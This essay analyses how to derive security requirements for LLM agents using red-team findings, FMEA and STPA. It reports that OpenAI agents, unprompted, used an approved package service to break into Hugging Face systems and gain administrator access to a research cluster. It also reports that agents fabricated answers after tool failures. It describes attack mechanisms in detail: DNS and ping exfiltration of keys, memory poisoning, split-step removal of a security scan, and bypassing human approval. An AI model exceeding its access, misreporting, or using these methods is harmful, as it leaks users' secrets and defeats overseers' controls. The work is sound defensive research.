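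The destination rule needs no human decision when traffic is sent, and it covers every program whose traffic passes through the filter. It could have stopped an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, in which planted instructions entered the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker inside the address of an invisible image. To stop the DNS leak as well, the filter must apply the rule to name lookups.

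The destination rule prevents an agent from reading documentation on a site that nobody thought to list. The list can also allow too much, as it did with huggingface.co, and an approved service may forward traffic elsewhere. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation with some safeguards off, were allowed to use a service that supplied software packages. With no outside attacker directing them, the agents used that service to make requests to the rest of the internet, broke into systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

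The secrecy rule restricts data rather than channels, so the agent can visit an unfamiliar site as long as the request contains no secrets. The rule also covers leaks that a filter on the agent's own traffic would miss. In an earlier attack on Microsoft Copilot, for example, the assistant hid private data in a link, and the user's click sent the data out. But the rule protects only files that someone has marked as secret. Once the agent has opened such a file, the rule may also block nearly as much as the destination rule, because everything the model writes afterward counts as secret.

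The four rules cannot simply be ranked from weak to strong. Any network traffic that breaks the secrecy rule also breaks the destination rule, because the data has gone to an unlisted destination, but plenty of harmless traffic breaks only the destination rule. So for network traffic, the secrecy rule is more permissive than the destination rule, even though it sounds more ambitious.

Any of these rules would have stopped the recorded attack, so applying the counterfactual test to that one trace is not enough to choose between them. Comparing them requires other attacks and ordinary tasks. The same attack rerun with `nslookup` would get past the ping rule, and the approval rule would interrupt routine package installation. The requirement proposed earlier for the command runner is a compromise because it demands approval for outside contact only after the agent has opened a credentials file,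 so the agent can install packages before then without interruption.

### Eleven attacks and five principles

Generalising further produces principles that apply to any computer system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assigns eleven real attacks on agents to five such principles. Its summary table ticks the principles that each attack violated:

| Principle | What it demands | Attacks ticked |
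|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the trusted part of the system | 2 |
| Complete mediation | The trusted part checks every request | 3 |
| Secure information flow | Information moves only where the policy allows | 11 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people's mistakes | 2 |

Every attack has a tick for secure information flow, so the principle doesn't help tell the attacks apart. One reason is that it covers information flowing both out of and into the agent. The DNS leak sent a secret out, whereas in an attack on Amp, another coding agent, the attacker's instructions came in and made the agent edit its own settings file, which let it run the attacker's commands. Splitting the principle by direction would at least distinguish stealing data from taking control.

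The other principles are more informative, but the ticks in the table are not entirely reliable. Three of the eleven rows differ from the text, although the same researchers wrote both. For the attack on ChatGPT's memory, the text lists a violation of least privilege because the app could contact any server at any time, but the table has no tick there. For an attack on the code editor Cursor, the text names complete mediation and tamper resistance, and the table omits both. For ChatGPT Operator, an agent that uses a browser, the table adds human weak link to the one violation named in the text. These differences suggest that the principles are too loosely defined for two engineers to classify a new finding the same way.

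The table works well enough for persuading AI researchers that old security principles apply to agents, which is the work's purpose, but it is less useful for deriving requirements. "Information flowed where it should not have" is true of nearly every successful attack, and an engineer would have to decide which flow to block before removing it and rerunning the attack. The defences the work suggests for individual attacks are much easier to test. For Amp, it proposes preventing the agent from changing its security settings. For a tool that printed the model's output directly to a terminal, it proposes removing the control codes that the terminal would execute. Each defence applies to a specific component and sets a condition that a tester can switch on and off.

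### Large collections of attack texts

One could also try to generalise by collecting many attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. NIST, the American standards agency, lists its own AI testing centre, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies as partners in the research. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, in 41 scenarios that involved tool calls, coding or operating a computer. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was hijacked at least once, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

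Gray Swan released 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen models but on none of the closed models. This does not show how often attacks transfer between models, since a company that publishes working attacks has good reason to pick ones that don't work on commercial products. Other attacks clearly do transfer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier competition with 22 models, 1.8 million attempts and more than 60,000 successes. The organisers turned the results into a benchmark whose attacks had a success rate of nearly 100% against every agent they tested.

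Attack texts alone cannot explain this difference. Qwen may have a weakness that the closed models lack, or the 95 texts may be worded in a way that works on Qwen. The same ambiguity arises when a company updates its agent and an old attack stops working. The update may have removed the weakness, or a reworded attack may still succeed.

### Explanations that a trace can refute

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, tried to remove this ambiguity by storing explanations instead of texts. Their automated red team attacked Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Each agent ran on three models from other companies (MiniMax M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and faced tasks from three benchmarks, for a total of 18 settings. In AgentHazard, the attacker is the user and spreads a harmful request over several messages. In AgentDyn, the attacker plants text in the results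 of tools for shopping, software projects and daily life. DTap uses both routes, in business software such as customer and patient record systems.

In each round, one copy of a language model writes a hypothesis that includes the mechanism, the predicted failure and a result that would falsify it. Another copy then writes an attack to test the hypothesis. After the run, a third copy compares the trace with the hypothesis and marks it confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. If the agent does the harm in some other way, the hypothesis is not confirmed. Every ten rounds, a further copy with no memory of the search looks for vague hypotheses and for attacks that only fooled the benchmark's judge. All the copies run on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so the same model proposes and grades each hypothesis, though in separate conversations.

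One hypothesis was that an agent will remove a safety control if each step looks like routine maintenance. The attack was a series of requests for small edits to the file that controls how a company releases its software. Together, the edits removed a mandatory security scan. The outcomes that would falsify the hypothesis were written down in advance. They included the agent refusing, or agreeing only to an exception that needed somebody's approval, but the agent made all the edits.

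Mao and colleagues call a stored explanation a vulnerability concept. Each has a mechanism, an enabling condition, an example, a harmful outcome and a falsifier. Let *c* be the number of runs that confirmed a concept and *f* the number that falsified it. A concept enters the final collection if

*c* ≥ 3 and (*c* + 1) / (*c* + *f* + 2) ≥ 0.6,

and if at least one confirming run caused harm according to the benchmark's judge. The added 1 and 2 pull the score towards one half when there are few runs. With three confirmations, a concept survives one falsification, because 4/6 is about 0.67, but not two, because 4/7 is about 0.57. One concept in the collection has nine confirmations and five falsifications. A falsifier here lowers a score and doesn't eliminate the concept outright, which seems reasonable for systems that behave partly at random.

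The search produced 117 concepts in eight families. The largest, with 29 concepts, is claimed authorisation, in which the agent accepts a statement that someone has permission. The others are harm split across steps (23), a benign purpose as cover (19), a routine context as pretext (17), hijacking the goal of the task (12), forged signs of trust (9), manipulated outcomes (6) and fictional framing (2). Claimed authorisation appeared in 15 of the 18 settings and fictional framing in only two. A common pattern in the falsified hypotheses was that a mere assertion, such as a forged sender or a record of past consent, usually failed unless it gave the agent a step it had to complete before continuing.

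### How far the explanations carried over

To test the collection, Mao and colleagues froze it and made one attack attempt per task, on tasks the search had not used. On average, 47.0% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other automated methods. The collection also took fewer trial attacks to build.

The benchmarks' own published attacks, averaged in the same way, succeeded about 37% of the time without any search. That is higher than all five rival methods, and on DTap the published attacks did slightly better than the concepts. The rival methods had also searched with a different model, Qwen 3.7 Max. When Mao and colleagues ran their own search with Qwen against DeepSeek, it tied with the best rival on AgentHazard and led by one point on DTap and almost eleven on AgentDyn, but this comparison left out one strong rival. Storing explanations probably helps,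 but the headline figures overstate the benefit.

The test also doesn't check whether an attack succeeded for the reason the concept gives. The concept about removing a safety control was later used for a task in which the agent added a command that sent passwords and other settings to an outside server. This attack also used small, innocent-looking edits, but it didn't remove a safety control. The judge counted it as a success, which raised the collection's score. The 47.0% therefore measures how useful the concepts are for writing attacks, which is related to whether they are true but not the same.

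Experiments that removed parts of the method give better evidence for the explanations. Without the falsifier, the program accepted any harmful run as support without checking whether the stated mechanism had caused it, and success on unseen tasks fell by 13.36 points on average. This shows the value of checking the mechanism, but not how much of that value comes from writing the falsifier before the attack. Accepting concepts after one success instead of three confirmations lowered success by only about four points. In one setting, removing the copy that audited the search hardly changed success during the search, from 74.00% to 72.46%, but lowered success on unseen tasks by 17.78 points. A red team that measured success only during the search would have missed this larger drop.

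Concepts often carried over between models. On AgentHazard with Claude Code, concepts found on one model were, on average, 88% as successful on another model as that model's own concepts. DeepSeek's concepts succeeded 86.67% of the time on MiniMax, compared with 75.56% for MiniMax's own. But MiniMax's concepts succeeded only 43.33% of the time on Kimi, compared with 71.11% for Kimi's own. Moving concepts between Claude Code and Codex lowered success by six to nine points. Transfer between kinds of task was more erratic. Concepts from DTap succeeded 53.7% of the time on AgentHazard and 7.7% on AgentDyn.

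According to Mao and colleagues, a concept that fails on a new target is informative, because either the enabling condition is absent there or the explanation is wrong. But the program may also have written a poor attack, and with one attempt per task, we can't tell which of the three caused a failure.

### Repairs aimed at enabling conditions

During the search, the program never removed an enabling condition. For example, one concept was that agents accept a claim of ownership in place of credentials when nothing independently checks who may take a privileged action. Eight confirmations and no falsifications show that agents behaved this way when there was no such check, but not that adding one would stop the attack.

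Mao and colleagues tested this separately, on AgentHazard. They designed one repair for each of the seven families that occurred there, enforced by the software around the model. The repair for claimed authorisation required a permission that the system's operator had recorded in advance. The repair for harm split across steps added up the changes so far and compared them with what the task allowed. The repair for forged signs of trust tracked where each piece of text came from, so that a claim in an untrusted document could not create a permission. They then reran identical attacks from the same starting state, with and without the repair, as a large-scale counterfactual test.

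The attack success rate fell by an average of 36.00 percentage points across the families. This average gives each family equal weight, although harm split across steps accounted for 253 of the 540 attacks and forged signs of trust for only nine. With all the repairs together, the success rate fell by 41.11 points, from about 76% to 35%. This is good evidence that many of the conditions enabled the attacks. About a third of the attacks still worked, and some of the repairs may have removed their condition only partly, or some attacks may have had another way to succeed. Fictional framing was especially persistent, and seven of its nine attacks against Kimi still worked after the repair.

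The attacks were recordings, so no attacker could adapt to the repairs. They also all came from the user, so it is unclear how well the repairs would work against the kind of prompt injection that caused the DNS leak.

The best alternative defence, Llama Guard 3, is a 2024 model that classifies incoming messages as safe or unsafe. It let through about 49% of the attacks, 14.44 percentage points more than the repairs. However, the repairs drew on the operator's written policy on which resources and changes each task allowed, and Llama Guard did not have this information. Some of the gain may therefore come from having any written policy rather than from knowing the enabling condition.

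Mao and colleagues report a fall in attack success but no test of how the repairs affect ordinary work, so their results don't show whether the repairs are usable. The repair for split harm seems the most likely to interfere, because developers often ask for changes that nobody listed when the task began. To find out, a tester would have to run legitimate tasks with the repairs on and count how many the agent still completes.

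## Failure modes: FMEA applied to agents

Mao and colleagues designed their repairs after watching attacks succeed. Engineers who build aircraft or cars can't wait for accidents, so they go through a design beforehand and ask how each part might fail. A failure mode is one way a component or step can fail to do its job. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick closed or leak. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a procedure for listing failure modes with their causes and effects, ranking them and deciding what to do about the worst. Several groups have recently applied FMEA to LLM agents, though some may have used only the name.

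### The military procedure

The classic version is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), usually called MIL-STD-1629A. The analyst first defines the system, including what counts as a failure, and draws diagrams of how its parts depend on one another. The analyst then fills in a worksheet for each part, with columns for the part and its function, its failure modes and their causes, the phase of the mission, the effects, the means of detection, anything that would limit the damage, and the severity. The analyst traces the effects on the part, the larger unit that contains it, and the whole system.

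The analyst checks each output against a short list of typical failure modes to avoid overlooking any. A part may operate too early, not operate when it should, work intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output or produce a degraded one. An agent's email tool could fail in all of these ways. For example, it could operate too early by sending a draft before the user has finished it.

Severity has four classes, from catastrophic (death or the loss of the aircraft, tank or ship) to minor (an unscheduled repair). Designers must deal with failures in the top two classes first. If they can't eliminate or control one, they must present alternatives to the customer.

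The standard excludes software from its scope. It requires analysts to treat each failure as the only one in the system. If a failure would go undetected, they must also add a second failure and look for combinations that could be catastrophic. The foreword says the most common criticism of these analyses was that they did little to improve designs, mainly because engineers did them too late and in isolation.

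### Severity times occurrence times detection

The military procedure ranks failures by severity and probability. Car makers commonly use three scores, which PTC's *RPNs*, a help page from an engineering software company, defines on scales from 1 to 10. Severity (*S*) is 10 for the worst effect, occurrence (*O*) is 10 for the most frequent failure and detection (*D*) is 10 for the failure that is hardest to detect. Their product is the risk priority number:

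RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

The risk priority number runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team works down the list from the highest number. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes a six-step procedure in which the team identifies functions, failure modes, causes and effects, then does the scoring, and finally proposes remedies.

Ranking failures by the product of their severity, occurrence and detection scores can put a minor failure above a catastrophic one. Suppose an agent could delete a company's only backup. The severity is 10, but the failure is rare and easy to notice, so occurrence and detection each score 2 and the product is 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. A failure that garbles some reports scores 4 on every scale, for a product of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the team fixes the reports first. The low detection score also doesn't make sense for the backup, because noticing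 the deletion afterwards does not bring the data back.

A score of 10 is worse than a 4, but the scale doesn't define how much worse. An article in the trade magazine Quality Digest argues that multiplying such scores is therefore invalid. The occurrence table in the *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, from the British reliability society SARS, illustrates the problem. A rating of 2 corresponds to a failure rate of one in 100,000 and a rating of 4 to one in 1,000, so a hundredfold increase only doubles the product. Ratings of 4, 5 and 6 all correspond to the same rate, so an analyst who picks 6 instead of 4 raises the product by half for the same failure rate. Radiotherapy specialists still multiply the scores. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) acknowledges that the occurrence and detection scales are "highly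 non-linear" but keeps the multiplication for consistency and convenience.

A newer handbook from the American and German car industries no longer multiplies the three ratings. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, engineers instead look up the combination in an action-priority table, so low ratings elsewhere can't cancel out a high severity. This would rank the backup higher. However, someone still has to rate occurrence, which is the hardest of the three to rate for attacks.

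### One row for the DNS leak

Here is how an analyst might fill in the row for the DNS leak in Claude Code, with the columns set out downwards:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Permission check for shell commands |
| Function | Hold harmful commands until the developer approves them |
| Failure mode | A command that contacts another computer runs without approval |
| Cause | The list of exceptions includes `ping`, `nslookup`, `host` and `dig` |
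| Effect on the agent | The agent can send out what it has read |
| Effect on the developer | A stranger obtains an API key |
| Detection | The developer sees no request |
| Limits on the damage | The model sometimes refuses |
| Severity | 8 |
| Detection score | 9 |
| Action | Exempt no command that can contact another computer |

The last cell is nearly a requirement: the permission check shall not exempt any command that can contact another computer. This is essentially the approval rule from the earlier comparison of four rules.

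But I would not give FMEA much credit for it, because the row depends on hindsight. When the key leaked, every component, from the file reader to `ping`, worked as designed. An analyst going through the standard list of failures for `ping` would have written down "no reply", "late reply" and perhaps "wrong address", none of which leaks a key.

The row exists only because its second cell describes the function in terms of harm. If the cell had read "ask about every command that is not on the list", the permission check would have worked as described and there would be no failure to enter. The military standard derives failure modes from the stated requirements and the agreed definition of failure, so an analyst has to know roughly what the requirement is before recognising a violation. FMEA then helps to divide the requirement among the components.

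The row also covers only one component. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes the later leak through huggingface.co, which used the agent's web-fetching tool. That tool would have its own row, and the action in the table above would not affect it. To cover both leaks, an analyst has to start from the stolen key and work back through every component that could have sent it. A different method, STPA, starts from harm that arises between working parts.

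A component's failure can sometimes prevent an attack. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues from Microsoft's AI red team, describes a test of an email assistant that decides for itself what to remember. The red team sent it an email with an instruction to forward all later correspondence about the company's code to an outsider. The assistant stored the instruction and obeyed it for four of ten test emails. For the other six, it did not check its memory before replying. When the red team added a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to check its memory first, the attack's success rate rose to over 80%. In an FMEA of this assistant, "does not consult memory" would be a failure mode, and the added line would be a sensible remedy, even though it made the attack more likely to succeed.

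### How often does an attack occur?

An occurrence score makes sense for accidental failures because a team can count them. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) made agents' tools fail on purpose. The agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases, and in 6% to 26% of runs with a fault they confidently made up an answer. The kind of fault mattered more than the model. Fabrication reached 38% when a tool returned partial data, but after an outright denial, agents mostly reported honestly that they had failed. A designer could turn this into an FMEA row and then a requirement, for example that a tool with incomplete results shall return an explicit error. These percentages apply only once a tool has failed, so to get an occurrence score, the team would multiply them by its own tools' failure rate, which it can find in its logs.

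Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so an occurrence score based on random sampling can understate the risk. A source file containing instructions for leaking a key through `ping` might turn up by chance once in many millions of files, which would justify the lowest occurrence score, but an attacker who wants the key will write that file.

Even a measured attack success rate doesn't settle the score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave way to 0.05% of one class of injections, a rate that falls between ratings 3 and 4 in SARS's table. If attempts succeed independently of one another, an attacker who makes *n* of them at a success rate of *p* has a chance of

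1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

of succeeding at least once. With *p* = 0.0005 and 2,000 attempts, this is about 63%, and the rating goes up to 9 or 10. If the row for the DNS leak had this success rate, its risk priority number would be 8 × 4 × 9 = 288 for one attempt and 8 × 10 × 9 = 720 for a patient attacker. The agent is the same in both cases.

Teams can score the attacker's effort instead of the attack's frequency, as security engineers already do. OSV's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, breaks down the DNS leak's severity score of 7.1. It records that the attack works over a network, has low complexity, needs no privileges and only requires the victim to use the product. The scoring system has no field for how often attacks happen. These facts are easier to establish than a frequency, but they go out of date. The finder of the DNS leak got the four usable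 commands by asking Claude, and after publication anyone could copy the method. Effort scores therefore need regular revision, especially while the models that help attackers keep improving.

Exposure is another substitute. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, stress that a count of failures becomes a rate only when divided by the amount of use, such as task-hours or tool calls. Their example is 479 occasions when self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads. Ranking the companies by the raw count gives a different order from ranking them by the count per mile. For prompt injection, the natural measure of exposure might be the number of runs in which the agent reads text that an outsider could have written. A team can count and reduce these runs, but an attacker can increase them, for example by sending more email.

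Engineers can also assume an attack has happened and analyse only its effects. The military standard includes a companion procedure for this, damage mode and effects analysis, in which analysts assume a given weapon hit and assess whether the aircraft or ship can carry on. For an agent, the analyst assumes that the model will write whatever tool call the attacker wants, then checks what each of the other components would let through. Failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis, a security variant of FMEA from 2014, keeps an estimate of likelihood and adds the weakness and the attacker to each row.

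It seems best to leave occurrence out of rows about attacks, rank those rows by severity, and use effort and exposure only to break ties. This makes the list of urgent problems longer, because an analyst can no longer dismiss a catastrophe as unlikely. For example, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes a row for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns in training to trick its human reviewers. The row lists occurrence as "low but non-zero" and severity as catastrophic, which produces an extreme score that justifies heavy investment. Almost any imaginable disaster would get the same result, so a team can't decide where to spend its money based on severity alone.

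### FMEA on a running agent

In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) used severity classes from the FMEA tradition to sort alerts from automatic monitors of an agent that checks accounts for an audit. They generated documents for 120 fictional companies and planted one error in the documents of 100 of them. The agent processed those 100 sets both with and without the error, and the other 20 only without errors, for 220 runs in total. The monitors raised 10,453 alerts. Fixed rules sent the 243 alerts rated "critical" to people and the rest to automatic tracking, which reduced the number for human review by a factor of 43.

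The reduction is less impressive than it sounds. Of the 243 critical alerts, 220 came from a mistake in the test setup, which had counted hidden Mac system files as documents, leaving 23. Boston and colleagues had also assigned severities to the monitors in advance, so the small share of critical alerts mostly reflects those assignments. They did not check whether the people who received the alerts would have found the most serious problems.

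The agent read every document as if it were an invoice, and this defect caused 10,057 of the alerts rated "marginal". Together with a second defect, which prevented related documents from being compared, it left the agent unable to report any of the planted errors. A failure that misses significant errors is critical on the paper's scale, but the monitor's alerts carried a low rating, so the rules sent all 10,057 to tracking without human review. Boston and colleagues still recognised the defect because it produced about 46 alerts in every run, with or without a planted error. In a conventional FMEA, the defect would have been entered once and rated by its effect on the audit.

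The full method also uses probability and exposure, but the experiment used only severity, because an artificial test can't show how often a failure would recur in real use. The experiment included no attacks.

### Tables without scores

Pan and colleagues propose an "AI-FMEA" with twelve failure modes, including memory poisoning, unsafe actions and loss of information between agents. For each, they list typical causes, signs a monitor could detect, and controls. They also assign each failure mode to one or more of four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. They do not score the failure modes and have not tried the AI-FMEA on an agent. Some of the controls are close to testable. For an agent that escapes from a test environment, they suggest lists of permitted destinations, which is the destination rule from the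 DNS example. Others, such as "least privilege", can't be tested until someone specifies which privileges a particular agent needs.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a report for Australia's Gradient Institute, considers groups of agents that one organisation controls. It describes six failure modes, several of which can't be attributed to any single agent. In "monoculture collapse", for example, agents built on similar models all fail on the same input, so using one to check another achieves little. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce each other's mistakes until they reach a false consensus. An analyst who examined the agents one at a time would miss both.

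Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode, which is a mechanism, from a risk, which also includes probability and severity. They recommend simulations and red teaming, followed by tests in which the possible harm gradually increases, but leave the measurements to the organisations that run the agents. They do not cover how to judge severity, how to choose remedies or any adversarial scenarios, so an organisation that wanted requirements against prompt injection would still have to do most of the work itself.

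### Do failures stay within one component?

Each row in an FMEA begins with one component, so the method works best when each failure can be traced to a single component. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and sorted them into 34 types. Of the 361 root causes they counted, 101 were mismatches between the data one component produced and what another expected. Another 79 were changes in outside software the project relied on. Both kinds of cause arise where separately developed pieces of software interact. In one project, different steps recorded the agent's state with different fields, and a later step crashed when it looked for a missing field.

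The symptom sometimes identifies the cause. Changes in outside software caused 26 of 28 failed installations. An agent that behaves oddly without crashing is harder to diagnose, because mishandled state caused only half of those 24 cases. Errors in an agent's own steps and errors in calling the model also often led to the same kind of crash, some way from where they started.

An FMEA can cover failures between components if it is done carefully. Under the military standard, the analysis includes the failure modes of interfaces as well as parts, so the connection between the model's output and the program that reads it should have its own row. Covering every connection is a lot of work, because ten components have up to 45 pairwise connections. An agent that can choose its own tools may also use connections that nobody drew in the diagram.

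The study has limits as evidence about attacks. Its statistics show which faults, symptoms and causes occur together, but not whether one produced another, and its sample includes only bugs that developers noticed and recorded on GitHub. In the DNS leak, the components exchanged data in the expected form, so a study of mismatches and crashes would be unlikely to detect that kind of failure.

### From a name to a requirement

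Bryan and colleagues produced a taxonomy of failures, though they describe their work as a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A taxonomy names failures so that people can recognise and count them, whereas an FMEA establishes what would cause each failure in a particular system, what would follow and what has to change. The taxonomy lists 27 failure modes, mostly with a description and a sample scenario, but rates none of them. Six are new security failures, such as an attacker taking over an agent or adding a malicious one to a group. All six have the same list of possible effects, including harm to users and denial of service, so readers can't use the effects to decide which to fix first.

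The list also mixes things that FMEA puts in separate columns. "Incorrect permissions" is a cause, "human-in-the-loop bypass" is something an attacker does, and "organizational knowledge loss" is an effect. The mixing does little harm to the list's purpose in Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), which is to help engineers think about how their systems could fail. But a requirement usually has to act on the cause, so the distinction matters more to someone writing one.

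Labels can even suggest the wrong repair. MITRE's record of the DNS leak uses a standard category for programs that fail to neutralise special characters in a command. An engineer who relied on that label might filter characters and leave the list of exceptions unchanged.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes after a year of attacks on deployed agents. In one of them, an attacker introduces information early in a session that biases the agent's later steps, though no single step looks suspicious. The red team reports that it got around human approval with "very high frequency", but doesn't give the number of attempts or successes needed to calculate a rate. Microsoft calls the new version "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" and tells developers to ask whether each failure mode can occur in their system,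 under what conditions, and what would detect or prevent it.

Some of the advice that comes with the update is already specific enough to test. To stop an agent from describing a dangerous action in harmless words, Microsoft recommends generating the approval request from the underlying tool calls rather than the agent's description. A developer could write this as a requirement: the approval screen shall show the tool, target and data of each call that will run, and shall take none of this text from the agent's account. A tester can give the agent a misleading description and check that the screen matches the call. This requirement does not protect users who, after many requests, approve them without reading, which Microsoft lists among the ways its red team's attacks succeeded. That needs a separate requirement, perhaps a limit on how many requests an agent may make in an hour.

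## Hazards and unsafe control actions: STPA applied to agents

FMEA starts with a component failure, so it was an awkward fit for the DNS leak, where every component worked as designed. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, starts with the harm. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which no person, program or rule kept the system out of a dangerous state. This can happen with or without a component failure.

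### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe an incident in which rental cars stopped ferry service in Washington state, even though the cars, their anti-theft devices and the ferries all worked as intended. To deter thieves, a rental company had installed a device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The cars moved with their engines off when they were on a ferry, so the devices disabled them, and service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

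NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in a similar way. Sensors in its legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which was normal for the sensors but missing from the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. The sensors, software and engines would each have passed a separate test against their own requirements.

Leveson and Thomas report in the STPA Handbook that in every comparison with FMEA and similar methods, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. This is weak evidence that STPA is better, because Leveson created the method and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for details of the comparisons. The ferry and the lander are better evidence that analysts using STPA look for different kinds of causes.

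*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) applies the same thinking to LLM agents. It borrows from research on human error the distinction between the "person approach", which attributes an accident to an individual, who then gets more training, and the "system approach", which changes the surroundings so that inevitable errors do less damage. Retraining a model after an attack is the person approach. The five-page paper matches common causes of human error with weaknesses of agents (fatigue, for example, corresponds to a task that needs more context than the model can process), but does not analyse a particular system.

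### The four steps

The analyst first lists the losses, which are whatever the people involved find unacceptable, from deaths to a leak of sensitive information. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. For a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard, because the engineers can control whether it happens but can't control the wind or move the nearby city. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about ten hazards, none of which should name a component or contain the word "unsafe". Reversing a hazard produces a first constraint, such as that the plant must not release radioactive material.

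The second step is to draw a diagram of the control structure. Commands run downwards from each controller to whatever it controls, and feedback runs upwards. A controller can be a person or a program, and it chooses commands using a process model, its representation of the current situation. A downward arrow means that the controller can send a command, not that the recipient will carry it out. This suits language models, which may not follow the instructions they receive.

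In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. The hazard can arise in four ways: the controller does not give the command, gives it at all, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time. An aircraft's automatic brakes, for example, can cause an accident if they fail to brake on landing, brake during take-off, brake too late after touchdown or release too soon. Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete, which may be true, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts.

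In the last step, analysts work out how each unsafe control action could happen and how a correct command could fail to take effect. On a wet runway, for instance, an aircraft's wheels may slide instead of spinning, so the brake computer does not detect the landing and does not brake. Analysts turn the results into constraints on particular controllers.

Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, made an early proposal to apply STPA to a language model that would answer questions about military planning orders. STPA is more useful for agents, because they also issue commands.

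### Attackers, and accidents that have already happened

William Young and Leveson presented a security version, STPA-Sec, in 2013. The steps are the same, except that in the last one the analyst also considers how an adversary could cause each scenario. Using the handbook, the analyst checks whether someone could inject, fake, alter, intercept or read a command or feedback. Prompt injection is one example, because the attacker alters a file whose contents return to the model as feedback. The analyst doesn't need to estimate how often anyone will try this, which avoids the problem with FMEA's occurrence score.

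STPA-Sec is less helpful when the loss is an information leak, because the diagram shows commands and feedback but not where a particular piece of data goes. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* therefore adds data flows and applies the adapted method to software updates for cars. In the DNS leak, too, the analyst has to trace the key through the diagram.

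Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) works backwards from an accident to find out why the existing controls did not prevent the loss. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* uses the example of Comair flight 5191, which crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after taking off from the wrong runway, which was too short. The aircraft had no physical failure, and the analysis looks beyond the pilots' mistakes. Construction work had made their airport chart wrong, and the airline had received a notice about the change without passing it on. A single air traffic controller was doing two jobs on too little sleep. For each person or organisation, the analyst records its responsibilities, what it did wrong, what it believed and why its actions made sense at the time. The lecture notes compare fixing only the symptoms to a game of "whack a mole", and the comparison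 also fits patching an agent one attack at a time.

CAST also works for security incidents. MIT-(IC)3's *Cyber Safety* (2015) applies the method's nine steps to the theft of customer data from the American retailer TJX. The hazard is that the system allows unauthorised access to customer information, a wording that does not depend on how the intruders got in.

STPA-Sec is better than CAST for deriving a requirement from a red-team finding. CAST can be applied because a finding is an accident that someone caused on purpose. It is the right tool for the company that built the agent, which can ask its engineers why they thought a command was harmless. But an outsider rarely has access to those reasons, and explaining one accident does not produce a rule for preventing others. In STPA-Sec, the finding supplies the loss and one unsafe control action, and the analyst then goes through the remaining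 headings to look for attacks that the red team did not try.

### The DNS leak as a control problem

The following analysis is a reconstruction from the published accounts of the leak. It has two losses:

- L1: an outsider obtains a secret from the developer's machine.
- L2: the developer can't get ordinary work done with the agent.

Without L2, the safest agent would be one that does nothing. The hazards follow from the losses:

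- H1: data from a secret file leaves the machine for a destination that the developer has not approved (leads to L1).
- H2: commands that ordinary work requires do not run (leads to L2).

H1 does not mention `ping`, prompt injection or an attacker. No loss occurs if the key goes to a domain whose owner never checks the DNS lookups, but neither the developer nor Anthropic controls who owns the domain.

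The developer is at the top of the control diagram, where they give tasks to the model and answer approval requests. The model sends each shell command to the approval gate, which either releases it to the shell at once or first shows it to the developer. The shell runs the command, which may send traffic over the network. As feedback, the model receives the command's output and the contents of any files it has opened, and the developer sees the approval requests and the agent's messages.

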